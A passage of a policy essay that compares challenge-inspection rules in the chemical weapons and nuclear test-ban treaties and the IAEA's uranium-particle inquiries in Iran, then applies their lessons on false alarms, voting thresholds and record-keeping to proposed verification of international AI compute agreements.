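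States have had suspicions that could have prompted a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Syria gave up 1,300 tons of chemicals after it joined in 2013. American officials later said there was "no doubt" that it had secretly kept some, and The Century Foundation described intelligence about suspicious activity at one Syrian air base, Shayrat. The procedure was designed for specific suspicions about a named place, but no state requested an inspection.

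The threat of an inspection may deter some governments from violating the treaty at hidden sites, though nobody can count the violations it prevented. Syria is evidence against this deterrent effect. In July 2020 the Executive Council discussed an OPCW investigation that found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

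Another explanation is that accusing a state in public is risky. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) concludes from cases under the chemical and biological weapons treaties that even a formal request for clarification "creates a very public stage", which states could misuse, and that states can build confidence more easily behind the scenes. An inspection is riskier still, because if the team finds nothing, the suspect can claim that international inspectors have cleared it, and the accuser may have revealed what its spies know.

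Custom adds to this reluctance. Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that a state can request a challenge inspection at any stage, but that the treaty encourages states to treat it as a last resort. The longer the procedure goes unused, the graver an accusation the first request would seem.

Finally, states found alternatives to challenge inspections. The OPCW lists special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, organised case by case in response to the use or threatened use of chemical weapons. In the British and German cases, the evidence was on the territory of the state that wanted help, so inspectors did not need to enter another country against its will. Britain was still using such alternatives in November 2026. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of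 the States Parties* accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, cited a Ukrainian national report, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

The substitutes explain the record best where the evidence was accessible. They don't explain the American accusations against Iran, where the possible harm from a failed public accusation is a better explanation. Practical obstacles are real but probably matter least. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies.

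Some analysts want a state to request the first challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) examined a possible request over the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria, and described it as "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections". Others have warned that the procedure will stop deterring violations if it remains unused.

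The OPCW Secretariat cannot start any investigation itself, as the Director-General reminded the Council in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). A government always has to make the accusation, whereas some researchers propose automatic triggers for AI.

### How the test-ban organisation clears earthquakes

The test-ban treaty will enter into force only when all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. Several have not, and Baker judged in 2023 that the treaty was not on track to enter into force. Until it does, no state can request an inspection under it. The CTBTO, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, already operates the monitoring network, and its data centre publishes bulletins of the events the network detects.

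Under the treaty's protocol, the data centre screens out events that look natural or look like man-made events other than nuclear explosions. Its analysts cautiously apply criteria such as an event's depth and the strength of its surface waves relative to its P waves. Because depth estimates are imprecise, they screen out an event for its depth only if the whole margin of error is deeper than about 10 kilometres. With a margin of 8 kilometres either way, they would screen out an event with an estimated depth of 25 kilometres but keep one at 15, although the second is probably an earthquake too.

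A workload classifier flags whatever looks enough like training. The test-ban treaty's International Data Centre instead clears events that look enough like earthquakes and makes no claim about the rest. Its serious mistake would be to clear a nuclear explosion, so it accepts a long list of uncleared events. If it left even a tenth of 20,000 events a year uncleared, the list would contain 2,000.

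Under the test-ban treaty, states decide for themselves whether an event is suspicious. The treaty text published by the CTBTO gives every member access to all the data, raw and processed, and makes each one responsible for how it uses them. The Secretariat may not say whether a state has complied, according to *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists.

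The benefit of this arrangement is that no state is accused when a cautious filter fails to screen out an event. "Not screened out" should mean only that there wasn't enough evidence to clear the event. The risk is that officials or journalists will take it to mean "suspected explosion". American officials suspected an explosion after the 1997 tremor, even though they had much better evidence to go on. States with few seismologists also have to rely on the judgement of states with many.

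A computing agreement could copy the method. Software would clear plainly permitted jobs, and a technical body would check the records of the rest. This approach would suit a site with many customers better than a monitor that classifies every remaining job as probable training. But it would work only if the software cleared nearly all jobs. Otherwise the technical body would have more unexplained jobs than it could check.

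### The route to an inspection under the test-ban treaty

Under the test-ban treaty, as under the chemical weapons treaty, states should try to clear up a doubt before requesting an inspection, but the deadlines at this stage are shorter. Article IV, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), gives a state 48 hours to answer a question, compared with 10 days under the chemical weapons treaty. A state can also ask through the 51-member Executive Council, which must pass the question on within 24 hours. The same 48-hour limit applies to the answer, and the Council informs all other states in the treaty of the question and the answer.

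Under the test-ban treaty, a state requesting an inspection needs technical evidence from the international monitoring network, from its own satellites, sensors or aircraft, or from both. An informant's report alone would not seem to be enough. During the negotiations, some governments wanted to exclude national data because only a few states had advanced means of collecting it and might use it selectively. The United States insisted on including national data.

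After a request, the Director-General immediately asks the suspected state to explain the event. The state has 72 hours to reply, and the Council has 96 hours from the request to decide. The American analysis describes this timetable as a compromise between governments that wanted a full technical evaluation first and others that feared short-lived traces of an explosion would disappear during the delay. A slow answer hurts the suspected state, because the Council may vote before the answer arrives.

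Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote for an inspection. The negotiators argued for a long time over two models. Under the "red light" model, an inspection would go ahead unless the Council stopped it, as in the chemical weapons treaty. Under the "green light" model, the Council would have to approve it, and some states wanted to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. Thirty is halfway between that and a simple majority of 26. If the Council approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

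The treaty's protocol limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. Inspectors searching for a buried explosion need a large area because seismologists cannot locate a small event exactly. The limit prevents a state from using one tremor as a reason to search a whole region. An inspection area around the 1997 tremor could not have reached the Russian test site, which was at least 100 kilometres away.

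Under the test-ban treaty, the host may close sites of up to 4 square kilometres each within the inspection area. Together they may cover up to 50 square kilometres, which is 5 per cent of the largest possible area. The host may also shroud sensitive equipment and restrict radiation measurements to what the inspection needs. As in the chemical weapons treaty, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, and it must offer other evidence about what it closes. It may not use these protections to hide a violation. Inspectors practised the procedure in a five-week exercise in Jordan in 2014, but a host's cooperation in an exercise does not show how a government would behave under a real accusation.

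The test-ban treaty allows heavier penalties for abuse than the chemical weapons treaty. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider measures against the requesting state. It can charge that state for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. As in the chemical weapons treaty, an honest mistake carries no penalty.

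That distinction would be hard to apply to classifier flags. A state that relied on an agreed classifier could always claim good faith, and at the false-alarm rates measured in 2026 it would have a new reason for suspicion every day. Penalties for abuse would restrain a hostile state only if the agreement also specified how much evidence beyond a single flag a request must contain.

### The two votes as thresholds

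The treaties differ most in how they treat abstentions, which in effect count against an inspection under the test-ban rule and for it under the chemical weapons rule. Suppose that in a council of 51, 20 members support an inspection, 10 oppose it and 21 abstain. Under the test-ban rule, the request fails because it is 10 votes short. In similar proportions, a council of 41 would have 16 in favour, 8 against and 17 abstaining. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead because opponents are 23 votes short of stopping it.

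The test-ban treaty also changes the default as an inspection proceeds.

| Decision | If too few members vote | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: start an inspection | it goes ahead | 31 of 41 against |
| Test ban: start an inspection | it does not happen | 30 of 51 in favour |
| Test ban: continue after a report at 25 days | it continues | 26 of 51 against |
| Test ban: drill for radioactive samples | no drilling | 26 of 51 in favour |
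| Test ban: continue beyond 60 days | it ends | 26 of 51 in favour |
| Test ban: end early, as the inspectors recommend | it ends | 34 of 51 against |

An invented example shows how the two rules for starting an inspection affect errors. Suppose each Council member independently has a 70 per cent chance of voting for an inspection if the suspicion is right and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong, and otherwise votes against. Under the test-ban rule, about 97 per cent of justified requests and 13 per cent of unjustified ones would go ahead. Under the chemical weapons rule, more than 99.9 per cent of both would.

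The assumptions that make the test-ban council look like an excellent filter are too generous. Governments vote with their allies, so their errors cluster, as a classifier's errors cluster in particular jobs. Suppose instead that each council consists of three blocs of about equal size, and that all the members of a bloc cast the same vote, with the same chance of error as a single member.

| | Justified requests that go ahead | Unjustified requests that go ahead |
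|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons rule, independent votes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Chemical weapons rule, three blocs | 97% | 88% |
| Test-ban rule, independent votes | 97% | 13% |
| Test-ban rule, three blocs | 78% | 50% |

If members vote in blocs, the test-ban rule would block more than a fifth of justified requests and still approve half of unjustified ones. A vote separates the two better when members judge the evidence for themselves. The test-ban treaty makes this somewhat easier because the suspected state's explanation is due a day before the vote. Members of the chemical weapons council have 12 hours to decide and may have no explanation from the state, which suits their narrower task of stopping abuse.

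Once a state requests an inspection, the chemical weapons rule makes a missed violation less likely, but it exposes innocent states to more inspections. Its defenders can reply that an inspection is the quickest way for an innocent state to clear itself. The test-ban rule spares innocent states some inspections, but refusing a request leaves the accusation unresolved. The accuser can say that its rival's friends blocked the inspection, and the accused has no inspectors' report to show.

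Neither rule does anything until a state makes a request, and the vote is only one of three steps in catching a violator:

$$P(\text{caught})=P(\text{request})\times P(\text{allowed}\mid\text{request})\times P(\text{found}\mid\text{inspection}).$$

The chemical weapons treaty sets the middle factor close to 1, but no state has requested a challenge inspection in 28 years, so the first factor has kept the product at or near zero. Governments seem to have privately applied a much higher threshold than the treaty's. The absence of abusive requests is therefore weak evidence of how well the 31-vote rule would restrain a hostile state.

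If each flag on a computing job required a minister to accuse a rival by name, states might well ignore most flags, including correct ones. A compute agreement could avoid this by changing the voting default from one step to the next, as the test-ban treaty does. Comparing a flagged job with the operator's records reveals little and involves no accusation, so it could go ahead unless a council voted to stop it. Sending inspectors into the data centre could then require the council's approval, and the council would see the result of the comparison before voting.

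## Unexplained uranium particles in Iran and the duty to explain

Checking a flagged job against records helps only if the host can explain the job and someone else can test the explanation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced this problem in Iran, where its inspectors found traces of undeclared uranium, first in 2003 and again from 2019. Iran said the first traces had arrived on imported machine parts, and the evidence largely supported this. The agency rejected most of Iran's explanations for the later traces, and in June 2025 its Board of Governors, a council of member states, found Iran in breach of its obligations.

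### How a cotton swipe finds uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires it to declare its nuclear material, so that inspectors can check that none has gone into weapons. Measuring the declared material cannot reveal undeclared material, so inspectors also look for traces of it.

According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, every nuclear process releases small amounts of material, however well sealed the equipment. Inspectors collect these traces by wiping surfaces with cotton squares 10 centimetres on a side. The IAEA says that its laboratory in Austria replaces each sample's identity with a code, and that 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries do some of the analysis. It also says the instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram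 of uranium. A trillionth of a gram is roughly the mass of a grain of uranium oxide half a thousandth of a millimetre across.

Analysts then measure the isotopes in single particles. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share and leaves behind depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature and forms mainly in reactors, so its presence suggests that some of the material has been through one.

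Such a sensitive method also picks up innocent contamination, because a second-hand machine can carry dust from its previous owner's plant. The agency therefore treats an undeclared particle as an anomaly and asks the state to explain it. In classifier terms, the threshold is extremely low, but the sample also contains evidence of its origin, which allows a second test.

### Contaminated centrifuge parts, 2003 to 2008

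In June 2003 the agency reported that Iran had failed to declare some imported uranium and what it had done with it, according to IAEA (2003). That summer, samples from a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz contained highly enriched uranium. Iran said that it had not enriched any uranium and that the particles came from centrifuge parts that were already contaminated when it bought them, according to PBS (2003). Centrifuges are the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

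The agency neither accepted nor rejected this at first. Arms Control Today reported that the agency could envisage "a number of possible scenarios", and a US official suggested that Iran might have tested centrifuges with uranium gas imported from China in 1991. That autumn, the IAEA reported that more sampling at Natanz had found other kinds of particle that did not match Iran's declared inventory.

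Iran's conduct made its explanation harder to believe. According to *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* in the Los Angeles Times, Iran kept inspectors out of a workshop called Kalaye Electric for several months and did construction work there. Once inside, inspectors found highly enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had secretly assembled and tested centrifuges there from 1997 to 2002. The contamination in one room suggested more than trace quantities.

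The agency could still test the explanation, because particles brought in on the parts should match uranium from the supplier's plants. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the agency traced the parts to Pakistan and found that the contamination appeared to match uranium enriched there. But inspectors had also found uranium enriched to 36 per cent at Kalaye and a second workshop, and its source was still in question. In early 2006 the agency was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones (IAEA, 2006). In 2020 it told Iran that certain new particles resembled earlier ones "originating from imported centrifuge components", citing a 2008 report.

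Iran's explanation was therefore right about much of the contamination, although checking it took years. It did not clear the workshop, because Iran had hidden the centrifuge work itself. An operator could likewise truthfully explain one flagged job while hiding another job.

### Particles at four undeclared places

The IAEA described the second case in two reports to its Board, both titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*: one from 2022 and a longer one from 2025, which the Board had requested in November 2024. The case began in September 2018 with a public allegation that a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district held nuclear material. The IAEA says it could not at first confirm the allegation, so it watched the site on commercial satellite images instead of questioning Iran. Starting that November, it saw someone scraping the ground there.

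In January 2019 the agency asked Iran for clarification, and Iran replied that there was no undeclared material. Swipes that inspectors took in February contained processed natural uranium, and later analysis also found low-enriched particles, some containing uranium-236.

In July and August 2019 the agency asked about three more places and supplied photographs. Iran did not answer, and in January 2020 it refused access to two of the places, Varamin and Marivan. The Board called on Iran to cooperate in June, Iran agreed to visits in August, and swipes from both places contained processed uranium. The particles at Varamin were found 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings there. The agency did not sample the fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had cleared and levelled it long before.

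The table gives Iran's main explanations and the agency's checks.

| Place | Iran's explanation | How the agency checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | a scrap yard, perhaps holding a machine from a uranium plant at Bandar Abbas | sampled the plant; particles at the yard lacked key impurities common there | not technically credible |
| Varamin | a sodium sulphate works until 2004 | compared satellite images and swipes | evidence did not support it |
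| Marivan | a mine run by an organisation from another country | asked that country, which saw no link to the particles in 2021 | "possible explanation" in 2023, after Iran pointed to the miners' instruments |
| Turquzabad and Varamin | sabotage by outsiders | asked for evidence, including camera footage | unsupported |

The impurity test shows how much a physical sample can prove. Suppose nine in ten particles from the Bandar Abbas plant carry the impurities. If scrap from the plant were the source, the probability that five randomly chosen particles would all lack them is about 1 in 100,000. Particles from one machine may share a history, in which case the probability would be higher, but the particles still lacked the impurities expected under the scrap-yard explanation.

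The agency considered an explanation "technically credible" only if it agreed with the composition of the particles and with independent evidence such as satellite images, and covered all the findings. Iran did not have to prove that its account was true. The National (2023) reported that the agency had no more questions about the particles at Marivan once Iran suggested they came from the miners' "laboratory instruments and equipment". The agency still believed that Iran had carried out explosive tests there in 2003. It described the issue as "no longer outstanding", and in 2025 stressed that this did not mean resolved. It had used the same phrase about Lavisan-Shian after running out of ways to check.

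Inspectors settled a separate question much faster at Fordow, a declared enrichment plant that they already monitored. Early in 2023 they found particles there enriched to 83.7 per cent. Iran blamed fluctuations in the enrichment process, and by the end of May the agency had closed the matter because the explanation was "not inconsistent" with its data (Liechtenstein, 2023, *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP*).

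### What the supplier's papers revealed

Between 1995 and 2000, Iran secretly made uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory. It declared the experiments in 2003, and the agency put the leftover material under seal. Almost all of it came from a compound that Iran had bought from one foreign source, and the export papers gave the compound's proportion of uranium-236. The agency's measurements confirmed that figure, so it could be used to identify the material.

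In 2022 Iran dissolved the leftovers at another plant, and the agency found that the uranium-236 was more dilute than it should have been. If *r* is the proportion in the laboratory's uranium, *r*′ the proportion in the tank and *M* the total uranium in the tank, the amount that came from the laboratory is

$$m=M\,\frac{r'}{r},$$

provided the added uranium contained no uranium-236. In an invented case, Iran declares 100 kilograms from the laboratory and the tank holds 100 kilograms, but the proportion is only 95 per cent of the fingerprint. Then 95 kilograms came from the laboratory and 5 from elsewhere.

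Iran said that the tank had previously held an unknown amount of uranium, which was common at that plant. That could account for the added 5 kilograms, but not for the 5 declared kilograms that never arrived. The agency concluded that Iran's 2003 declaration had been wrong, because the material had been under seal ever since. Iran instead concluded from the seal that nothing could be missing. In 2024 it submitted corrected accounts and then withdrew them.

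The agency found the same fingerprint in particles from Turquzabad. A supplier's record could have supported an innocent explanation, but in this case it pointed towards undeclared material.

### Iran's objections

Iran replied at length before the Board voted. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), denied having any undeclared material and called sabotage the most probable source of the particles. It made several other objections:

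- The Board had closed its inquiry into Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, so the agency was reopening a settled case.
- The allegations rested on photographs and documents from Israel, an enemy that Iran accused of killing its scientists, and they were forged.
- The agency had raised several claims for the first time in its 2025 report, without discussing them with Iran.
- Iran had allowed visits voluntarily and accepted far more inspections than comparable states, and the agency had found no credible sign of a current weapons programme.

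The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found the first objection unconvincing, because Iran still had to account for its nuclear material regardless of what had happened to the inquiry into weapons work. The second objection is stronger against the agency's account of the 2003 explosive tests than against the particle evidence, because inspectors collected the particles themselves. The agency had also matched the photographs to satellite images and to what its inspectors saw on the ground.

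Iran's complaint about new claims is stronger. The agency acknowledged that Iran had learned of the matching fingerprint only recently and might need more time to answer, while Iran said it had received no information about the fingerprint. The two also disagreed about the security cameras at Turquzabad. Iran said it had installed them after the warehouse became public, so they could not have filmed a saboteur. The agency said earlier photographs showed the cameras, and Iran said nobody had shown it these photographs.

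Some of the particles at Turquzabad contained up to 18 per cent uranium-235, and the agency had no assessment of where they came from. Iran said it did not know either. An innocent state could also be unable to explain such particles, and a cloud provider could be unable to explain a flagged job run by a customer who has since left.

### How the burden of explanation moved

The burden of explanation changed hands several times between 2018 and 2025.

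| Stage | Who had to produce evidence | Standard | By when | What followed if it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public allegation, 2018 | the agency | support from its own sources | no deadline | it asked Iran nothing |
| Questions with photographs, 2019 | Iran | an answer | no date reported | a request for access, then a Board resolution |
| Particles, from 2019 | Iran | a technically credible explanation | 20 March 2022, under a joint timetable | a report that Iran's declarations might be incomplete |
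| Explanation offered | the agency | a check against samples, images and other states' information | two weeks to send further questions | the agency could stop asking without accepting the account |
| Claim of sabotage | Iran | evidence of the act | no date reported | the agency kept its assessment |
| Board resolutions, 2020 to 2025 | Iran | explanations, documents and access | "without delay" | a finding of non-compliance |

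Iran faced few immediate consequences for not answering. It first answered the questions about Marivan in August 2021, two years after the agency asked them. The March 2022 timetable sped up the process. Iran delivered its written answers a day early, and the two sides met within weeks. But on 30 May the agency could still only report that Iran's explanations were not credible.

The agency and Iran also disagreed about whether Iran had a legal duty to answer questions about possible undeclared material. The agency said it did, but Iran said the agency had not given enough detail to create such a duty. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places. After that, the agency depended more on what Iran chose to explain.

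### The vote of June 2025 and what followed

After five earlier resolutions, the Board adopted a sixth on 12 June 2025, again titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It passed by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). The Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It did not have to establish what the uranium was for, because the failure to explain it was the breach. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons. Iran's reply that nobody had shown a diversion does not contradict this, since the two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof.

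*Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) had urged the Board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. The Board put off deciding when to report to the Council. Iran reportedly announced plans for a new enrichment plant, and on 13 June Israel launched a military operation against Iran. American strikes followed that month.

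The particles then became a smaller part of the dispute. Iran refused inspectors access to the bombed sites. Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the Board passed another resolution in November and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming safeguards there. By June 2026 the agency had been unable for nearly a year to verify uranium that Iran had previously declared, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites*.

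The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution passed on 10 June by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, repeated the finding of non-compliance. It urgently demanded that Iran account for its nuclear material and allow access to check it, but these demands no longer mentioned the particles. The Board had still not decided when to report to the Security Council.

### Evidence that survives the event

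Outsiders could test Iran's explanations because they had a physical sample and information from a supplier. The agency could compare the composition of the particles with that of uranium from Pakistan and Bandar Abbas, and the export papers gave the fingerprint of the laboratory's uranium.

A finished computing job would leave no equivalent of swipe samples or export papers unless someone had kept one in advance, because the next job overwrites the chips' memory. The nearest equivalent to a swipe sample would be saved copies of the model and a recording of part of the job, which inspectors could check by rerunning that part. The equivalent of export papers would be logs held by someone other than the operator, such as a customer. A chip maker's sales records would show where the chips went but not what they ran.

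Whether an operator had to keep such records affects how much its silence proves. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged job was a violation change by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{no explanation}\mid\text{violation})}{P(\text{no explanation}\mid\text{permitted work})}.$$

Suppose that 1 flag in 32 is real, as at the error rates calculated earlier, and that violators fail to explain their flags 95 per cent of the time. If operators don't have to keep records and innocent ones fail 80 per cent of the time, only about 1 unexplained flag in 27 is real. If all operators must keep records and innocent ones fail only 2 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of unexplained flags are real. These figures are invented, and a violator might also forge its records. They still suggest that an agreement should first require operators to keep records, and only then attach consequences to failing to explain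 a flag.

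## Proposals for AI agreements: what a flag triggers and how a job could be explained

In Iran's case, an agency could test the country's explanations and a Board could rule on them. Computing has no equivalent, but in four proposals from 2024 to 2026, researchers describe what would follow a suspicious signal. None is in force, and they differ on who would judge the signal and what an operator would have to show.

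### What starts an inquiry

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can separate training from inference when a state is trying to cheat. They suggest that inspectors first read a program's code, confirm that it runs inference on a particular model, and record the chips' power draw while it runs. That recording becomes an approved signature, and afterwards the inspectors no longer need the code and only check that the power draw stays close to the recording.

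With this method, as with Kimpson's detector, an inspector checks whether a job looks like approved work, so any job without a signature looks suspicious. The natural response would be another code review, which would give the job a signature. A weather centre with 30 simulation programs would need 30 reviews before it could work undisturbed, and more whenever its software changed. Signatures can also go out of date even if the software stays the same, as Kimpson's short reference recordings did.

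In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new inspectorate with a monitoring network that could trigger a challenge inspection automatically when it detects an anomaly. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary telemetry. They base the proposal on an analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones did, and those inspectors relied far more on remote monitoring. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, and they argue that verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse".

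Daley describes a weaker bargain in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let it be monitored. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare narrow reports of chip use with chip inventories, and would request managed access if the evidence suggested a breach. Large training runs would remain legal, so an operator could explain a flagged run by pointing to its declaration.

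*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, where a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate continuous monitoring. Training runs above 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. These limits are low enough that 1,000 H100s, running at the speed the draft assumes, would reach the lower one in under three hours and the upper one in about 12 days. A company that adapted a model overnight on 1,000 chips would therefore need approval. A smaller job would not, so if a classifier flagged it, the operator would have no approval to show and would have to prove that the job was small.

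| Proposal | Who decides that a flag needs a response | Who must explain | An honest operator with an unusual job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | inspectors who compare power draw with an approved signature | the operator, through its code or records | probably needs a new code review |
| The 2025 draft agreement | the technical body on site, or any member state | the operator on site; its government if another state asks | may have to switch its chips off |
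| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | software, at a setting nobody has chosen yet | not specified | receives inspectors although nobody has accused it |
| Daley | a joint secretariat, under a standard that governments set | the operator, from records that the law requires | allows managed access if its records do not settle the matter |

Automatic triggers depend heavily on the false-alarm rate, especially if nobody reviews a flag before inspectors travel. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If an AI inspectorate monitored 1,300 data centres with the site-level detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, it would receive about 3,700 false triggers a day at one verdict every five minutes and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At one verdict a day and a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would receive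 about 475 a year, which a well-staffed inspectorate could handle. The proposal does not mention false alarms, and it lists the calibration of the triggers as work still to do.

A false alarm does less damage when software triggers the inspection, because the visit is less insulting than one demanded by a rival. Voluntary telemetry could cancel some of that benefit, since an operator that shares its readings gives the software more chances to flag it. A cautious company might therefore share nothing.

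### Who can order an inspection

Under the 2025 draft, any member state may raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. This step comes from the chemical weapons treaty, but the time limit is half the treaty's ten days because digital developments spread quickly. Five days is more than enough for an operator with good records, but a cloud provider might need longer just to find a former customer in another country.

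If doubt remains, the state can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. A state can receive at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Council agrees to change the limit.

The Council has to be unanimous, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Article X of the draft, which sets out the procedure, makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so each country could block inspections of its own sites. The rule would protect both from harassment, but it would also make challenge inspections nearly useless against the two states that do most frontier AI development. Any other state could receive 20 inspections a year because of false alarms and would have no vote on any of them.

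The draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, because each would want to reach its own conclusions. A false alarm about an American company would therefore reach Chinese analysts as soon as the body received it, perhaps before the company had explained anything. Daley's secretariat would receive only narrowly specified reports, which would leave more room to settle a flag quietly.

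### What happens while a job stays unexplained

Under Article VII of the draft, which covers chip monitoring, the technical body may decide that its methods cannot give enough assurance that certain chips are not doing forbidden work. The operator must then switch those chips off, even if the body has found no violation, and the body must keep verifying that they are off. An honest operator running an unusual job could therefore have to switch off its chips because the inspectors are uncertain. A weather service, for example, might miss its forecasts. Article VII and the articles on inspections (X) and disputes (XI) set no false-alarm rate, so they don't limit how often this could happen. The body may use lighter methods at sites that are unlikely to do AI work, which might help the weather service if the body applied the rule generously.

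Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, tolerates some unexplained work. At the draft's assumed speed, a run of 10²⁴ calculations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors had verified 99 per cent of them, the remaining 72,000 would be too few for a forbidden run, so the operator could leave a few strange jobs unexplained. After four months, though, the unexplained hours would add up to enough for a run above the limit, so over a year the site would have to keep them below about 0.3 per cent of its total. The same method could not rule out an unapproved medium-sized run, because a run of 10²² calculations needs only 2,800 chip-hours.

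Article XII, the most dangerous provision of the draft, lets a state take protective action if it has "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. That action can include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council reviews each action but need not approve it beforehand. Short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling. The article does not define "credible evidence". At the error rates calculated earlier, 31 of every 32 flags would be false, so an agreement that permits force should at least specify that a flag alone never counts as credible evidence.

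Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. He treats the acceptable level of risk as a political judgement, as with the inspection quotas of 1963. He is probably right that no technical body could choose a false-alarm rate alone, but he does not suggest a rate, so negotiators would still have to find one.

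He also warns that a state afraid of spying will share less data, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. False alarms would speed up this cycle, because a state discloses something whenever it explains a flag and gives its rival more reason to demand access whenever it doesn't. To slow the cycle, he proposes letting the inspected state check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

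### Sealing records before anyone asks

An operator can explain a job more convincingly if it locked in its evidence before anyone flagged the job. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online for criticism, describes a way to do this. Devices called network taps copy the traffic to and from AI servers and compute a hash of each piece, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

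Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data onto computers that are inside the monitored facility and have no outside connection. Software on these computers outputs a result in an agreed format, for example that the traffic came from inference on a declared model. Because the operator cannot know which records the verifier will choose, it has to keep all of them honestly.

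If a fraction *f* of the records conceals forbidden work and the verifier checks *q* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^q.$$

If forbidden work makes up 1 per cent of the records, a verifier who makes 300 checks has a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it. If it makes up only 0.1 per cent, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

Honest records can also fail a check. A stray particle may flip a bit in memory, or the checking software may wrongly reject an unusual but honest record. If 0.1 per cent of honest records failed, 3,000 checks at an honest site would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The verifier would get the same result from a site where 0.1 per cent of the records concealed training. According to the working draft, such a system would screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest record in 100,000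 failed, a million checks a day would still produce about ten failures.

The working draft warns that an agreement "will quickly collapse under false positives" if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. It calls for tests to identify the usual causes of false positives, and for an agreed series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of error or malice. It asks readers to suggest what those steps should be.

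A plausible early step is to check the neighbouring records. A flipped bit spoils a single record, whereas a large hidden job should cause many failures on the same chips over days. This check would clear many random errors while revealing little about the operator's work. It would not help an operator whose unusual software triggered a false alarm every time it ran.

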